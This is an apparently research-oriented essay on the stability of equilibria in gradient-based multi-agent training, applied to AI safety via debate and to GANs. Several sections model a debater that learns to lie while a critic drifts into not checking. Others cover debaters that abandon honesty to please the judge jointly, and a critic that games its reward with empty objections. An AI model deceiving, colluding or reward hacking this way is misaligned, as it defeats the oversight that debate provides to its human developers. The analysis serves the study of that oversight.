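*Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (Abdelgalil, Krstic and Poveda, 2026) studies players who can move only in certain directions, much as a car can't slide sideways. In one example, a player exploits the fact that a stable point need not be an equilibrium. The second player estimates its gradient by making small random trial moves, and the first player adds a fraction of those moves to its own. The second player then attributes the combined effect to its own moves alone. The rest point shifts but stays stable, even though the second player could now do better by moving alone. To do this, a debater would need access to its opponent's random trial moves, which debaters trained separately would not normally have.

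### Saddle points in linear-quadratic games

Mazumdar and colleagues looked for equilibria of this kind in linear-quadratic games, a benchmark in which two controllers steer the same system. The system's state z is a pair of numbers that changes by the rule

z_new = Az + B₁u₁ + B₂u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' inputs. Each player sets its input as a fixed linear function of the state, and pays a quadratic cost for the state and for its own input at every step. Both players want the state near zero, but each would rather the other made the effort, so they share some interests and not others.

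These games are useful here because solving a known set of equations gives their global Nash equilibria without any training. Mazumdar and colleagues varied two weights in the second player's cost and kept the other cost and input matrices fixed. For each setting of the weights, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1, then computed each game's equilibrium and the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian there. They repeated the experiment 10 times.

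At the worst settings, about 25 per cent of the games had a global Nash equilibrium that was a saddle point, which policy gradient would almost surely avoid. The lowest share is less clear, because the paper gives a range of 0 to 25 per cent but also reports at least 5 per cent for every setting tested.

The eigenvalues show that training leaves these equilibria, but not where it goes afterward. A companion paper, *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019), reports that the players settled into cycles and that their average strategy over a cycle was not the equilibrium. A developer therefore could not recover the equilibrium by averaging, although averaging does work in the zero-sum game f = xy, where the average position over a cycle is the equilibrium.

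Mazumdar and colleagues suggest that saddle-point equilibria are likely to be very common in more complicated games. Their experiment can't establish this, since the percentages depend on the matrices they chose. Finding the problem in such simple games is still notable, because policy gradient does find the optimum when a single controller faces a problem of this type.

### How much shared interest a debate can tolerate

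The calculations in this section are illustrations and do not come from the literature. In the spiralling zero-sum game from earlier, the debaters' own curvatures are 1 and their cross terms are 2 and −2. Adding a shared-interest term sxy to both costs changes the cross terms to 2 + s and −2 + s. Their product is s² − 4, so the eigenvalues become 1 ± √(s² − 4). The equilibrium is unstable only when s² − 4 exceeds 1, which for positive s means that s is greater than √5, or about 2.24.

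| s | Cross terms | Eigenvalues | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and −2 | 1 ± 2i | Stable, with spiralling |
| 1 | 3 and −1 | 1 ± 1.73i | Stable, with spiralling |
| 2 | 4 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Stable |
| 2.2 | 4.2 and 0.2 | 0.08 and 1.92 | Stable, but very slow to recover |
| 2.5 | 4.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and 2.5 | Saddle point |

For other curvatures a and d and an opposed part z, the threshold is √(ad + z²). So a shared term weaker than the opposed one can't destabilise the equilibrium in this model, and adding a small common bonus to a zero-sum debate should be harmless.

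Real debaters have many parameters, however, and opposition offsets a shared reward only in the directions in which the debaters are opposed. Suppose each debater also has a parameter for a phrasing convention that doesn't affect the verdict, again with an own curvature of 1. If a shared reward couples these two parameters, no opposed part offsets it, and the equilibrium becomes a saddle point once s exceeds 1, regardless of the contest over the verdict.

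A shared reward can make training leave the equilibrium if the debaters can increase it only by changing together, as when both would gain from a new convention but either would lose by adopting it alone. Other shared rewards can be harmless. A penalty on the total length of the transcript adds no cross term, because each debater's length enters it separately. A joint penalty w(x + y)² adds 2w to both cross terms, but it also adds 2w to both curvatures, and ad − bc rises from 5 to 5 + 4w.

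A penalty on a player's own text, such as a length limit, changes that player's curvature but not the cross terms. The debate run in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* combined a penalty of this kind with rewards that always summed to 1. The penalty means the game is no longer exactly zero-sum, but the cross terms still cancel, so every differential Nash equilibrium of the penalised game is stable. The penalty may still move the equilibrium. If it levels off for very long texts, it may also reduce the player's curvature there, and if the reduction is large enough, the point is no longer an equilibrium.

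This assumes that the length of a player's text depends only on that player's own parameters. A critic may write more about a long solution than a short one, and then a penalty on the critic's length also changes the critic's cross term. The other debater's cross term stays at 2 in the example. The critic's cross term would have to rise from −2 to above 0.5 before the equilibrium became unstable, and a mild penalty is unlikely to raise it that far.

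### Debate designs with shared interests

Many debate protocols are zero-sum by definition, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where one player receives R and the other −R. Some related designs are not zero-sum, such as the games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), where the players' interests agree when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

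In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) go further and propose fully cooperative debaters. A proposer suggests an answer and a responder raises objections, but both aim to minimise the number of wrong answers over many rounds. Neither knows at first which arguments the judge accepts.

In one example, the debaters know the answer to every question except one, and a single debate on that question reveals its answer. Cooperating debaters therefore make at most one mistake. Opposed debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret (their shortfall from the best possible play) can be wrong in half of all rounds. Their objectives depend on winning verdicts, and the proposer has to guess which argument will win on each new question.

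Lechner and colleagues constructed the example to separate the two designs, so it doesn't show that cooperation is usually better. The cooperative objective is also hard to turn into a reward, because the debaters never observe the true answers. If a developer found a shared reward and trained both debaters on it by gradient play, the result would be a potential game. Every attracting point would be a Nash equilibrium, but some equilibria could be saddle points.

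*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) includes a design in which two provers share a loss, and it analyzes their combined strategy as that of a single player. This excludes equilibria like the origin in the common-interest example, because a single player controlling both x and y could lower the loss by moving them in opposite directions. It also fits gradient play, because two players descending the same loss at the same rate move exactly as one player would.

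*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) describes another mixed case, a "cooperative yet adversarial" interaction in which pairs of small language models debated school mathematics problems over three rounds. Agents trained against a partner that learned to mislead them had slightly lower debate accuracy during training than agents trained without one, as one would expect. The experiment used a single run per setting and didn't measure stability, so it can't show whether either kind of training would stay at an equilibrium.

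### When leaving is an improvement

An equilibrium that training leaves may be worse for both players than the one it reaches. If (x⁴ + y⁴)/4 is added to the common cost x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2, the game has exactly three rest points, all of them Nash equilibria. The cost is 0 at the origin and −0.5 at the other two, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The origin is still a saddle point and the other two are stable, so training leaves the worst equilibrium for one that both players prefer. Mazumdar and colleagues make the same point about potential games, where avoiding saddle points means that training, if it converges, ends at a local minimum of the shared function.

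A debate with a shared-interest term is less reassuring. In the one-parameter model, training leaves the saddle point in a direction that always lowers the shared part of the cost. At s = 2.5, for example, y moves a third as far as x and in the opposite direction, and both debaters' costs fall. The zero-sum parts of their costs cancel in the sum, so any drop in the total must come from the shared part.

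Whether leaving is good therefore depends on what that reward measures. If it measures accuracy on questions with known answers, the debaters may be leaving a poor equilibrium for a more accurate one. If it measures how clear or agreeable the judge finds the debate, they could leave an honest equilibrium because both earn more by being agreeable than by pointing out each other's errors.

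## An honest debater and a critic who stops checking

Irving and colleagues described a cycle that could undo an honest equilibrium. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they forget how to expose lies. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

A pool of opponents saved from different steps of training can sometimes prevent such cycles, they wrote, but it isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained against such a pool, and later versions did without one. Go may be a poor guide here, because strong Go players keep attacking each other and so keep practising defence, whereas two honest debaters give each other no practice at catching lies.

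### The checking game

A game with only one probability per player reproduces the cycle. This game and its calculations are illustrations and do not come from the literature. A debater lies with probability p, and a critic checks the debater's claim with probability q. A check always exposes a lie. The debater's payoffs are below, and the critic's are their negatives.

| | Critic checks | Critic doesn't check |
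|---|---|---|
| Debater is honest | c | 0 |
| Debater lies | −1 | 1 |

The number c is an honest debater's gain from being checked. It is positive if the judge counts a failed challenge against the critic, and negative if the judge gives the critic some credit for a check that finds nothing.

The debater's expected payoff is p + cq − (2 + c)pq. Under gradient play the two probabilities therefore follow

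dp/dt = 1 − (2 + c)q  and  dq/dt = (2 + c)p − c,

except that neither can leave the range from 0 to 1. Lying pays when the critic checks less often than 1/(2 + c), and checking pays when the debater lies more often than c/(2 + c).

| c | Equilibria | What gradient play does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | p ≈ 0.048, q ≈ 0.476 | Circles in continuous time, spirals outwards with finite steps |
| 0 | p = 0 with any q from 0.5 to 1 | Returns to honesty, but noise moves q along the line |
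| −0.1 | p = 0, q = 1 | Reaches the equilibrium from every start |

With c = 0.1, there is no fully honest equilibrium. If the debater never lied, the critic would do better not to check, and the debater would then gain by lying. At the only equilibrium, the debater lies in nearly 5 per cent of debates, so even perfect training would leave some lies.

Neither player has any curvature at this mixed equilibrium, and the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian are ±2.1i. In continuous time, a small displacement circles the equilibrium about once every three units of time. With a step size of 0.1, each update increases the distance from the equilibrium by about 2.2 per cent, so the distance doubles in 32 updates. Changing the ratio of the two players' step sizes doesn't help, because the growth depends only on their product.

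The spiral stops growing when the debater's lying rate reaches zero. The critic then checks a little less at each update until lying benefits the debater again. From there the players repeat a loop of about 33 updates, in which the lying rate rises from zero to about 11 per cent and falls back to zero, while the checking rate varies between 42 and 55 per cent. This is a mild form of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared.

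With c = 0, the equilibria form a line. The debater is honest at all of them, but the critic's probability of checking, q, can be anything from 0.5 to 1. Once the debater stops lying, the critic's slope is zero, so nothing in the game keeps it checking. If noise moves q by about 0.01 per update, the typical drift after 400 updates is 0.2, enough to take q from 0.7 to the end of the line at 0.5.

When q is below one half, the debater gains by lying. Suppose q has fallen to 0.3 while the debater is still honest. The path is then a half circle around the point p = 0, q = 0.5. Lying rises to 20 per cent, the critic relearns to check, and the debater is honest again by the time q reaches 0.7. If q fell to 0.1 instead, lying would reach 40 per cent. The lying stops without intervention, but the further q has fallen, the more the debater lies before the critic relearns to check.

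In this model, a debater starts lying as soon as lying brings a higher reward than honesty. A language model learns only from the arguments it produces, so if it hardly ever lies, it may take a long time to learn to lie more, even when lying would be rewarded. Meanwhile, the critic's rate of checking could fall far below one half.

Any small penalty for checking turns the random drift into a steady one. For example, a length penalty on the critic's text would have the same effect on the critic as a small positive c, since a critic that checks has to write something.

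Irving and colleagues raised a related concern about debaters that might try to manipulate the judge. Developers are safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and also if the debate can correct a sudden large defection. They wrote that a system with only the first protection is probably not stable under large disturbances. When an honest debater faces a critic near q = 0.5, only the first protection holds.

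**With c = −0.1**, checking benefits the critic whether or not the debater lies. The critic checks more often until q = 1, and the debater then loses by lying. From any start, both players reach p = 0 and q = 1 within about 11 units of time. This equilibrium is strict and lies at a corner of the strategy space. The slopes there aren't zero, so the eigenvalue test does not apply. Both players stay there because their gradients push p down and q up, but p can't fall below 0 and q can't rise above 1.

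The critic gains only 0.1 by checking an honest claim, so a systematic error of more than 0.1 in its gradient would reverse the direction of learning. A larger reward for scrutiny would make the corner more secure, but if c falls below −1, a checked honest debater does worse than a checked liar and starts to lie. The model also assumes that every check is informative. A real critic could collect the reward by raising empty objections, and the judge would have to tell these apart from honest checks.

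### Why strict equilibria attract and mixed ones don't

The difference between c = 0.1 and c = −0.1 is an instance of a general result about no-regret learning. A player has no regret if, in the long run, its average payoff is at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. Commonly, the player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and plays actions with higher totals more often, with a penalty that prevents early commitment to one action.

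Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, proved that when all players learn this way in continuous time, only strict equilibria can be both stable and attracting. The result covers almost all games with finitely many actions, including non-zero-sum games.

Their proof tracks the running total of what each action would have earned. These earnings depend on the other players' choices but not on how often the player itself uses the action, so as the totals evolve, a region of starting points can change shape but never volume. An equilibrium at which every player mixes could attract nearby play only if the region around it shrank to a point, which constant volume rules out. If some actions have probability zero, the same argument applies to the smaller game without them. The argument doesn't apply to a strict equilibrium, because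 the best action's lead over the others can grow without limit while the player's strategy settles.

The game Jacobian leads to a similar conclusion. Each player's payoff is linear in their own mixed strategy, so the Jacobian's diagonal blocks are zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. At a fully mixed equilibrium, either some eigenvalue has a negative real part and the equilibrium repels, or every eigenvalue has zero real part.

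So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, studied the second case. They call a mixed equilibrium uniformly stable if its eigenvalues stay purely imaginary however each player rescales its own gradient. Every fully mixed equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game meets this condition, including the one in the checking game. Their main result is that if the condition holds throughout a neighbourhood, no nearby joint change benefits every player, ignoring the parts of each payoff that the player can't influence. This agrees with the earlier finding that shared interests destabilise equilibria.

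*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extends the no-regret result to the finite steps and noisy rewards used in training. The result holds even if each player sees only the payoff of the action it took. With small enough steps, play that starts close enough to a strict equilibrium converges to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired, and no mixed equilibrium has this property in a generic game. The probability can't be exactly 1, because an unlucky run of noise may move the players permanently away from the equilibrium.

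The checking game with c = 0 is not generic, because the critic's two actions earn the same payoff against an honest debater. But the proof that mixed equilibria are unstable only requires noise that sometimes makes the payoffs of two actions differ. If the judge makes independent errors, the proof also covers the points on the line where the critic checks only some of the time.

A debate has several turns, and Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, proved similar results for games with several stages. They also found a method that reaches a strict equilibrium exactly after finitely many updates, again with high probability. In this method, each player adds up its gradient steps and converts only the total into valid probabilities, so a single bad estimate no longer moves it off the equilibrium.

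The time this takes depends on how much better the equilibrium action is than the alternatives. For players who estimate their gradients from sampled rewards alone, halving that gap multiplies the estimated number of updates by more than eight. Training could therefore be very slow if the judge makes honesty only slightly better than lying. The theorem also assumes that each player stores a separate probability for every action in every state, which no language model does. The paper leaves neural networks to future work.

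Honest play by a language model is unlikely to be a strict equilibrium in the literal sense, since many wordings of an honest argument would win equally often. Ties between wordings are harmless if the opponent's best reply is the same to all of them. The tie at c = 0 is dangerous because the critic can drift to a strategy against which the debater does better by lying.

### Updates that look ahead

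Several changes to the update stop the outward spiral at c = 0.1. In the simplest, the players take turns, so the critic responds to the debater's new strategy instead of the old one. The distance to the equilibrium then stays bounded but doesn't shrink.

A look-ahead method, usually called extra-gradient, does move the players toward the equilibrium. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there and applies it from the original point. This replaces each eigenvalue λ by λ − ηλ², where η is the step size. For λ = ±2.1i and η = 0.1, the new eigenvalues are 0.44 ± 2.1i, and each update reduces the distance to the equilibrium by about 2.1 per cent. Optimistic gradient play needs only one gradient per step and reduces the distance by about 2.3 per cent.

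Hadiji and Sachs (2026), in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, worked out how large the steps can be when the players learn at different speeds. In games without curvature, stability depends on the product of the two step sizes, not their ratio. For optimistic gradient play in the checking game, the product must be below about 0.076, so a critic could take steps of 0.5 if the debater's steps were below 0.15. The ratio could determine stability in the quadratic games discussed earlier because the players there had curvature of their own.

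Most of their paper concerns optimistic exponential weights, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its predicted payoff. Near the mixed equilibrium of the checking game, their formula allows a product of up to about 6.7. They also proved convergence from any start that gives every action a positive probability, if the product is at most 1/6 (for payoffs no larger than 1) and the method has finitely many fixed points. The second condition fails at c = 0, because every pair with an honest debater is a fixed point.

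If the players apply only half of the look-ahead correction or less, the mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game is unstable at every step size. Very unequal step sizes may also hinder convergence. In experiments on a game that was not zero-sum, fewer starting points came close to the equilibrium within 10,000 updates as the ratio of the players' step sizes rose. Hadiji and Sachs couldn't tell whether the region of attraction had shrunk or convergence had only slowed.

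These results don't contradict the theorem of Flokas and colleagues, because the players in that theorem remember only their running totals. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) shows that for any finite game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium that satisfies a regularity condition, some learning rule with extra memory converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points, even though no player knows the others' payoffs.

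No single learning rule works for every game, however. Toonsi and Shamma constructed pairs of games where any rule that learns the mixed equilibrium of one game cannot learn that of the other. Some mixed equilibria can also be learned only by rules whose memory is unstable when it runs on its own, which is an undesirable property in a debater. A developer who found a rule that stabilised one debate game would have little assurance that it would still work after a change to the judge or the protocol.

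### Cycles that attract

At c = 0.1 in continuous time, each circle is only one of many, and a small push moves the players to another. In other games a particular cycle attracts nearby play, and then the corrections above may not help. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, give the example

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where ε is small and positive, x minimises f and y maximises it. The only rest point is the origin, and it repels. For small ε, play from nearby settles on a loop close to the circle of radius 1.15, which contains no rest point at all.

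Hsieh and colleagues proved that ordinary, look-ahead and optimistic methods all converge to such a loop with high probability if they start near it and use small steps that shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. The eigenvalues show why. The look-ahead correction's inward pull is proportional to the step size, so it fades as the steps shrink, while the game's outward push remains. Updating the players in turn doesn't prevent this either. In the simulations by Hsieh and colleagues, several second-order methods and Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts its step sizes, also failed on examples of this kind.

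Their second example has a stable rest point with a repelling loop around it and an attracting loop further out. Training that starts beyond the inner loop is very unlikely to reach the rest point. This point is not a Nash equilibrium, though they call it desirable. The maximising player's payoff curves upwards there, so that player would gain by moving either way.

An attracting loop can also surround a true equilibrium. Hsieh and colleagues give the example f = 10xy + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6, where the origin is a differential Nash equilibrium and attracts nearby play. Averaging the players' motion over one turn gives a repelling loop at a radius of about 0.63 and an attracting one at about 1.41. A debate game of this shape would have a stable honest equilibrium, but a run that started too far from it would cycle indefinitely. They left open whether such loops occur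 in large-scale training.

### Added curvature

Another remedy is to change the players' payoffs so that each has some curvature of its own. An entropy bonus, a small reward for acting unpredictably, does this. With a bonus of weight 0.1 for both players, the eigenvalues in the checking game at c = 0.1 change from ±2.1i to about 1.0 ± 2.0i. But the bonus also moves the equilibrium, so the debater lies 6.7 per cent of the time instead of 4.8.

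| Method, at c = 0.1 and step size 0.1 | Change in distance per update | Lying at the rest point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient play | +2.2% | 4.8% |
| Taking turns | None on average | 4.8% |
| Look-ahead | −2.1% | 4.8% |
| Optimistic | −2.3% | 4.8% |
| Entropy bonus of weight 0.1 | −7.8% | 6.7% |

So and Ma analysed this trade-off for players who repeatedly move a small fraction of the way towards their best reply under such a bonus. If the game has a unique mixed equilibrium that is uniformly stable throughout a neighbourhood, players who start nearby converge to a point close to it. A smaller bonus brings this point closer to the true equilibrium but requires smaller moves, so halving the error takes about four times as many updates. If the equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some forms of the bonus make the nearby point repel the players once the bonus is small, whatever the size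 of their moves.

An entropy bonus is poorly suited to honest equilibria because it rewards the debater for lying some of the time. At c = −0.1, training without the bonus would remove lying completely, but with a bonus of weight 0.2 the debater still lies in about 8 per cent of debates.

It would be better to add curvature only to the critic's payoff, by pulling the critic towards a strategy that checks often. Suppose we subtract a penalty of (w/2)(q − 0.8)² from that payoff. At c = 0, any positive weight w replaces the line of equilibria with a single attracting honest equilibrium at q = 0.8. At c = 0.1, a weight above about 0.31 is enough to make full honesty an attracting equilibrium. The developer needs a good critic to pull towards, and could use a copy saved while lies were still common.

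### Averages and opponent pools

Averaging lets the cycle continue and uses the players' average strategies over time as the result. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) states the classical theorem behind this. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. In the loop of 33 updates described above, the debater lies 4.8 per cent of the time on average and the critic checks 48 per cent of the time, which is very close to the equilibrium.

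Averaging a neural network's parameters does not average its behaviour. A developer could reproduce the average behaviour by picking a saved version at random for each question, but some of those versions would lie in 11 per cent of debates and others in none.

The theorem also requires a zero-sum game. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that, in general, no-regret play leads only to coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Flokas and colleagues point out that these equilibria can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. In games with curved payoffs, averages can fail even if the game is zero-sum. Hsieh and colleagues show an average that converges to a point where the players' payoff gradients aren't zero.

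The effect of an opponent pool depends on which opponents it keeps. At c = 0.1, checking is worthwhile for the critic if more than 4.8 per cent of the answers it sees are lies, whoever tells them. If a fifth of its opponents are old debaters who lie at least a quarter of the time, the critic learns to check every claim, even when the current debater is honest. Full honesty then becomes strict and attracting. At c = 0, any fixed share of liars among the critic's opponents is enough to produce this result.

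Training against a pool of recent opponents can make matters worse. After a long honest period, the pool contains no liars, so the critic gets no practice against them. Near the mixed equilibrium, the pool also makes each player respond to the other's past strategy, the opposite of looking ahead. If half of each player's opponents come from a pool that reaches back about 10 units of time, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 10 per cent per unit of time, even in continuous play.

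Developers who want a pool to prevent the cycle should therefore keep some early, dishonest debaters in it permanently. Even then, the critic practises only against the lies those debaters told. If the current debater finds a new kind of lie, the pool may not have given the critic any practice at exposing it.

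## What was measured in generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise into samples such as images, and a discriminator tries to tell these samples from real data. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator. Researchers have probably studied the local behaviour of GAN training more closely than any other adversarial training, because both players are large networks and training often failed to converge.

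### Local stability theory

The discriminator gives each sample x a score D(x), which is high if the sample looks real. The discriminator maximises the average of f(D(x)) over real data plus the average of f(−D(x)) over generated samples, and the generator minimises the same sum. In the original GAN, f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)). If the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, the game has an equilibrium where the generator does so and the discriminator scores every sample zero.

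The generator has no curvature of its own at the equilibrium, because every generator does equally well against a discriminator that scores everything zero. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that the equilibrium can still attract nearby strategies. In the two-parameter game from earlier, this is the case where a = 0 and c < 0. The eigenvalues then have sum −c and product b², both positive unless b is zero. With many parameters, the discriminator's curvature is enough for this attraction if every change to the generator alters the discriminator's slope. The theorem also allows flat directions that lead only to equivalent equilibria.

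The theorem also requires the function f to be curved at zero, which excludes the Wasserstein GAN, where f(t) = t. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that a Wasserstein GAN can circle its equilibrium forever. The main version of the theorem further requires generators near the equilibrium to produce samples in exactly the region where real data occur. Images probably violate this condition, because realistic images occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values, and a slightly wrong generator produces samples in a slightly different slice.

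In their 2018 paper, Mescheder and colleagues gave a counterexample with one parameter per player. All the real data are at 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator scores a sample x as ψx. The equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, and the eigenvalues there are ±f′(0)i, or ±0.5i with the original loss, so the players circle it. When θ = 0, the score is zero for every ψ, so nothing pulls ψ back to zero, and a nonzero ψ pushes the generator away from the data. Similarly, in the checking game at c = 0, an honest debater gives the critic no reason to keep checking.

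A penalty of (γ/2)ψ² on the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input supplies the missing curvature. The eigenvalues become γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²), with these values for the original loss:

| Penalty weight γ | Eigenvalues | Training near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles |
| 0.5 | 0.25 ± 0.43i | Spirals inwards |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Converges fastest, without rotation |
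| 4 | 0.06 and 3.94 | Converges slowly, without rotation |

Mescheder and colleagues then proved that penalties of this kind make the equilibrium attracting in more general GANs, provided the generator can match the data. They used such a penalty to train an image generator on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Without one, training soon produced samples with little variety. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) repeats the local stability calculation for a newer loss and again finds imaginary eigenvalues without a penalty and stability with one.

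### Eigenvalues of trained networks

The theory does not settle whether realistic networks rotate in this way or whether they stop at equilibria. Mescheder and colleagues report that their 2017 work found eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis for a GAN trained on a ring of small Gaussian clusters. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) extended the measurement to image data in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*.

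Finding the largest eigenvalues of the game Jacobian requires only its products with vectors. Berard and colleagues computed both players' gradients on a subset of the data, took their dot product with a fixed vector, and differentiated the result. This gives the transpose of the Jacobian times the vector, and the transpose has the same eigenvalues as the Jacobian. They then used these products in a standard iterative routine to find the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude. They repeated the procedure for each player's own block of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues show whether that player is at a minimum of its loss.

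The experiments used two kinds of GAN. NSGAN keeps the original discriminator loss but modifies the generator's, so the game isn't zero-sum. WGAN-GP is a Wasserstein GAN with a penalty on the discriminator's gradients. Both were trained on 10,000 points from a mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians, on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, and on the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The networks ranged from a single hidden layer of 100 units for the Gaussians to a deep residual network for the photographs.

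Plain gradient play gave unstable results even on the Gaussians, so the experiments there used the look-ahead method. The reported image results come mainly from ExtraAdam, a look-ahead version of Adam.

Almost all the models had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. NSGAN's complex eigenvalues cluster along the imaginary axis, while WGAN-GP's spread to the right of it, so WGAN-GP has stronger attraction for the same amount of rotation. Berard and colleagues published these spectra only as plots.

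They also checked for rotation using only gradients, by measuring the angle between the players' combined gradient and a straight line from the initial parameters to the final ones. Under pure attraction, the gradient lies along the line and reverses as the line passes the rest point. Rotation adds a bump to the plot of this angle near the end of the line. The bump appeared for both kinds of GAN on all three data sets.

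The gradients were small at the end of training, and in most models the computed eigenvalues all had positive real parts. But the generator's own curvature matrix had clearly negative eigenvalues in every model, so the generator was at a saddle of its loss rather than a minimum. In the NSGAN trained on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle too. These models still produced good samples. Berard and colleagues concluded that GAN training usually stops at points that are not local Nash equilibria but are stable because the opponent's responses keep a player from moving away.

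The evidence that these points aren't Nash equilibria is stronger than the evidence that they are stable. One clearly negative curvature rules out a local Nash equilibrium, but stability depends on all the eigenvalues, including small ones that the routine didn't compute. At least one of the main models had eigenvalues with negative real parts, and it performed about as well as the stable ones.

The eigenvalues also describe plain gradient play with equal learning rates for both players. ExtraAdam instead rescales each parameter's steps, and for NSGAN on MNIST the generator's learning rate was four times the discriminator's. Either difference could change which points are stable.

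*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) suggests that some of these points may be Stackelberg equilibria with the generator as leader. The paper generated games' second derivatives at random and looked for stable points that were not Stackelberg equilibria even though the follower was at a strict local optimum. Such points were hard to find, but random matrices may not resemble those of trained networks. This can't explain the NSGAN trained on CIFAR-10, because its follower, the discriminator, was at a saddle point, which isn't even a local best response.

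### Whether these games have Nash equilibria

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) examines whether GANs have a Nash equilibrium for training to reach. Its first experiment is much like the freezing check described earlier for debaters. Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three standard kinds of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, for 200,000 generator updates each, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000.

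With the discriminator frozen, the generator's loss fell rapidly in all six runs and the images lost their quality completely. The falling loss means that training had not reached a Nash equilibrium. The generator had learned to score well with the frozen discriminator without making realistic images. The experiment doesn't establish that training had settled at a stable point before the freeze, since the loss could also have fallen if the generator was still cycling.

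Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that some GANs have no Nash equilibrium. In their example, the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation greater than 1. The generator multiplies standard normal noise by a weight of at most 1 and adds a shift, so it can't match the spread of the data. In one dimension, it comes closest with a weight of 1 and no shift.

For a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator's best reply to the best generator is to score each sample by |x|, because the real data lie farther from zero on average. The generator can then raise its samples' scores without limit by shifting them all away from zero, so the best generator isn't part of an equilibrium. No other generator and discriminator form an equilibrium either, and the proof extends to several other GAN losses.

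If the generator's spread is too large instead, an equilibrium does exist, for example when σ < 1 and the weight must be at least 1. The discriminator then does best by scoring each sample x as −|x|, and the generator's best response is to use the smallest allowed weight and no shift. A generator's inability to match the data therefore doesn't by itself determine whether an equilibrium exists.

Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed the proximal equilibrium as a replacement for Nash equilibrium. The discriminator may adjust its strategy in reply to the generator, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that the proximal equilibrium approaches Nash equilibrium as the penalty for adjusting becomes very large, and Stackelberg equilibrium as it approaches zero.

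*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) proves, under different assumptions, that an equilibrium exists in a class of GANs even when the generator can't match the data. The proof relies on the game being convex in the generator's output distribution and concave in the discriminator's scores, though not necessarily in the networks' parameters. The example with normal distributions lacks this structure, because a mixture of two normal distributions is usually not normal.

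In *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes*, Zhang (2022) found that whether a Nash equilibrium exists can depend on what the discriminator can detect. The data were random signals whose statistics don't change when the signal shifts in time, and the generator could match their true distribution. With one family of discriminators, the game almost surely had no Nash equilibrium, because the players saw only finitely many samples. Nash equilibria did exist with discriminators whose output, like the data's statistics, didn't change with shifts in time.

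In a third family, good generators occurred at rest points where the discriminator was playing its worst response. Zhang ran gradient play near such a point with 10,000 data samples. Training looked nearly stable for 10,000 updates, but over a million updates the discriminator's payoff slowly rose in most runs. In continuous-time simulations, the generator's error stayed constant in most runs even when training was unstable.

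Some of the points that Berard and colleagues classed as stable could be slow saddles of this kind, because the eigenvalues they computed would not have included small negative ones.

### Measurements since 2025

No one appears to have published game Jacobian eigenvalues for a trained debate model. The closest recent measurement comes from another GAN. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (Foglia, Pisani and Colao, 2025) presents a version of the low-rank symplectic adjustment that needs less memory and compares it with Adam on MNIST. The researchers recorded both networks' parameters throughout training, reduced each record to 40 dimensions, and fitted the matrix that best predicted each reduced record from the one before. As in the finite-step test, stability requires this matrix's eigenvalues to have magnitude below 1.

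The largest eigenvalue magnitude was 2.81 for Adam and 1.12 and 1.14 for two versions of the new method. But those runs used a learning rate of 0.15, which suited the new method and was 150 times the best rate for Adam, so the comparison is weak evidence about Adam in normal use. Foglia and colleagues describe the new method's results as nearly marginal stability, although both values differ from 1 by more than 0.05, the margin they had set for borderline cases. The fit also covers the whole of training, so its eigenvalues may not match those at the final point.

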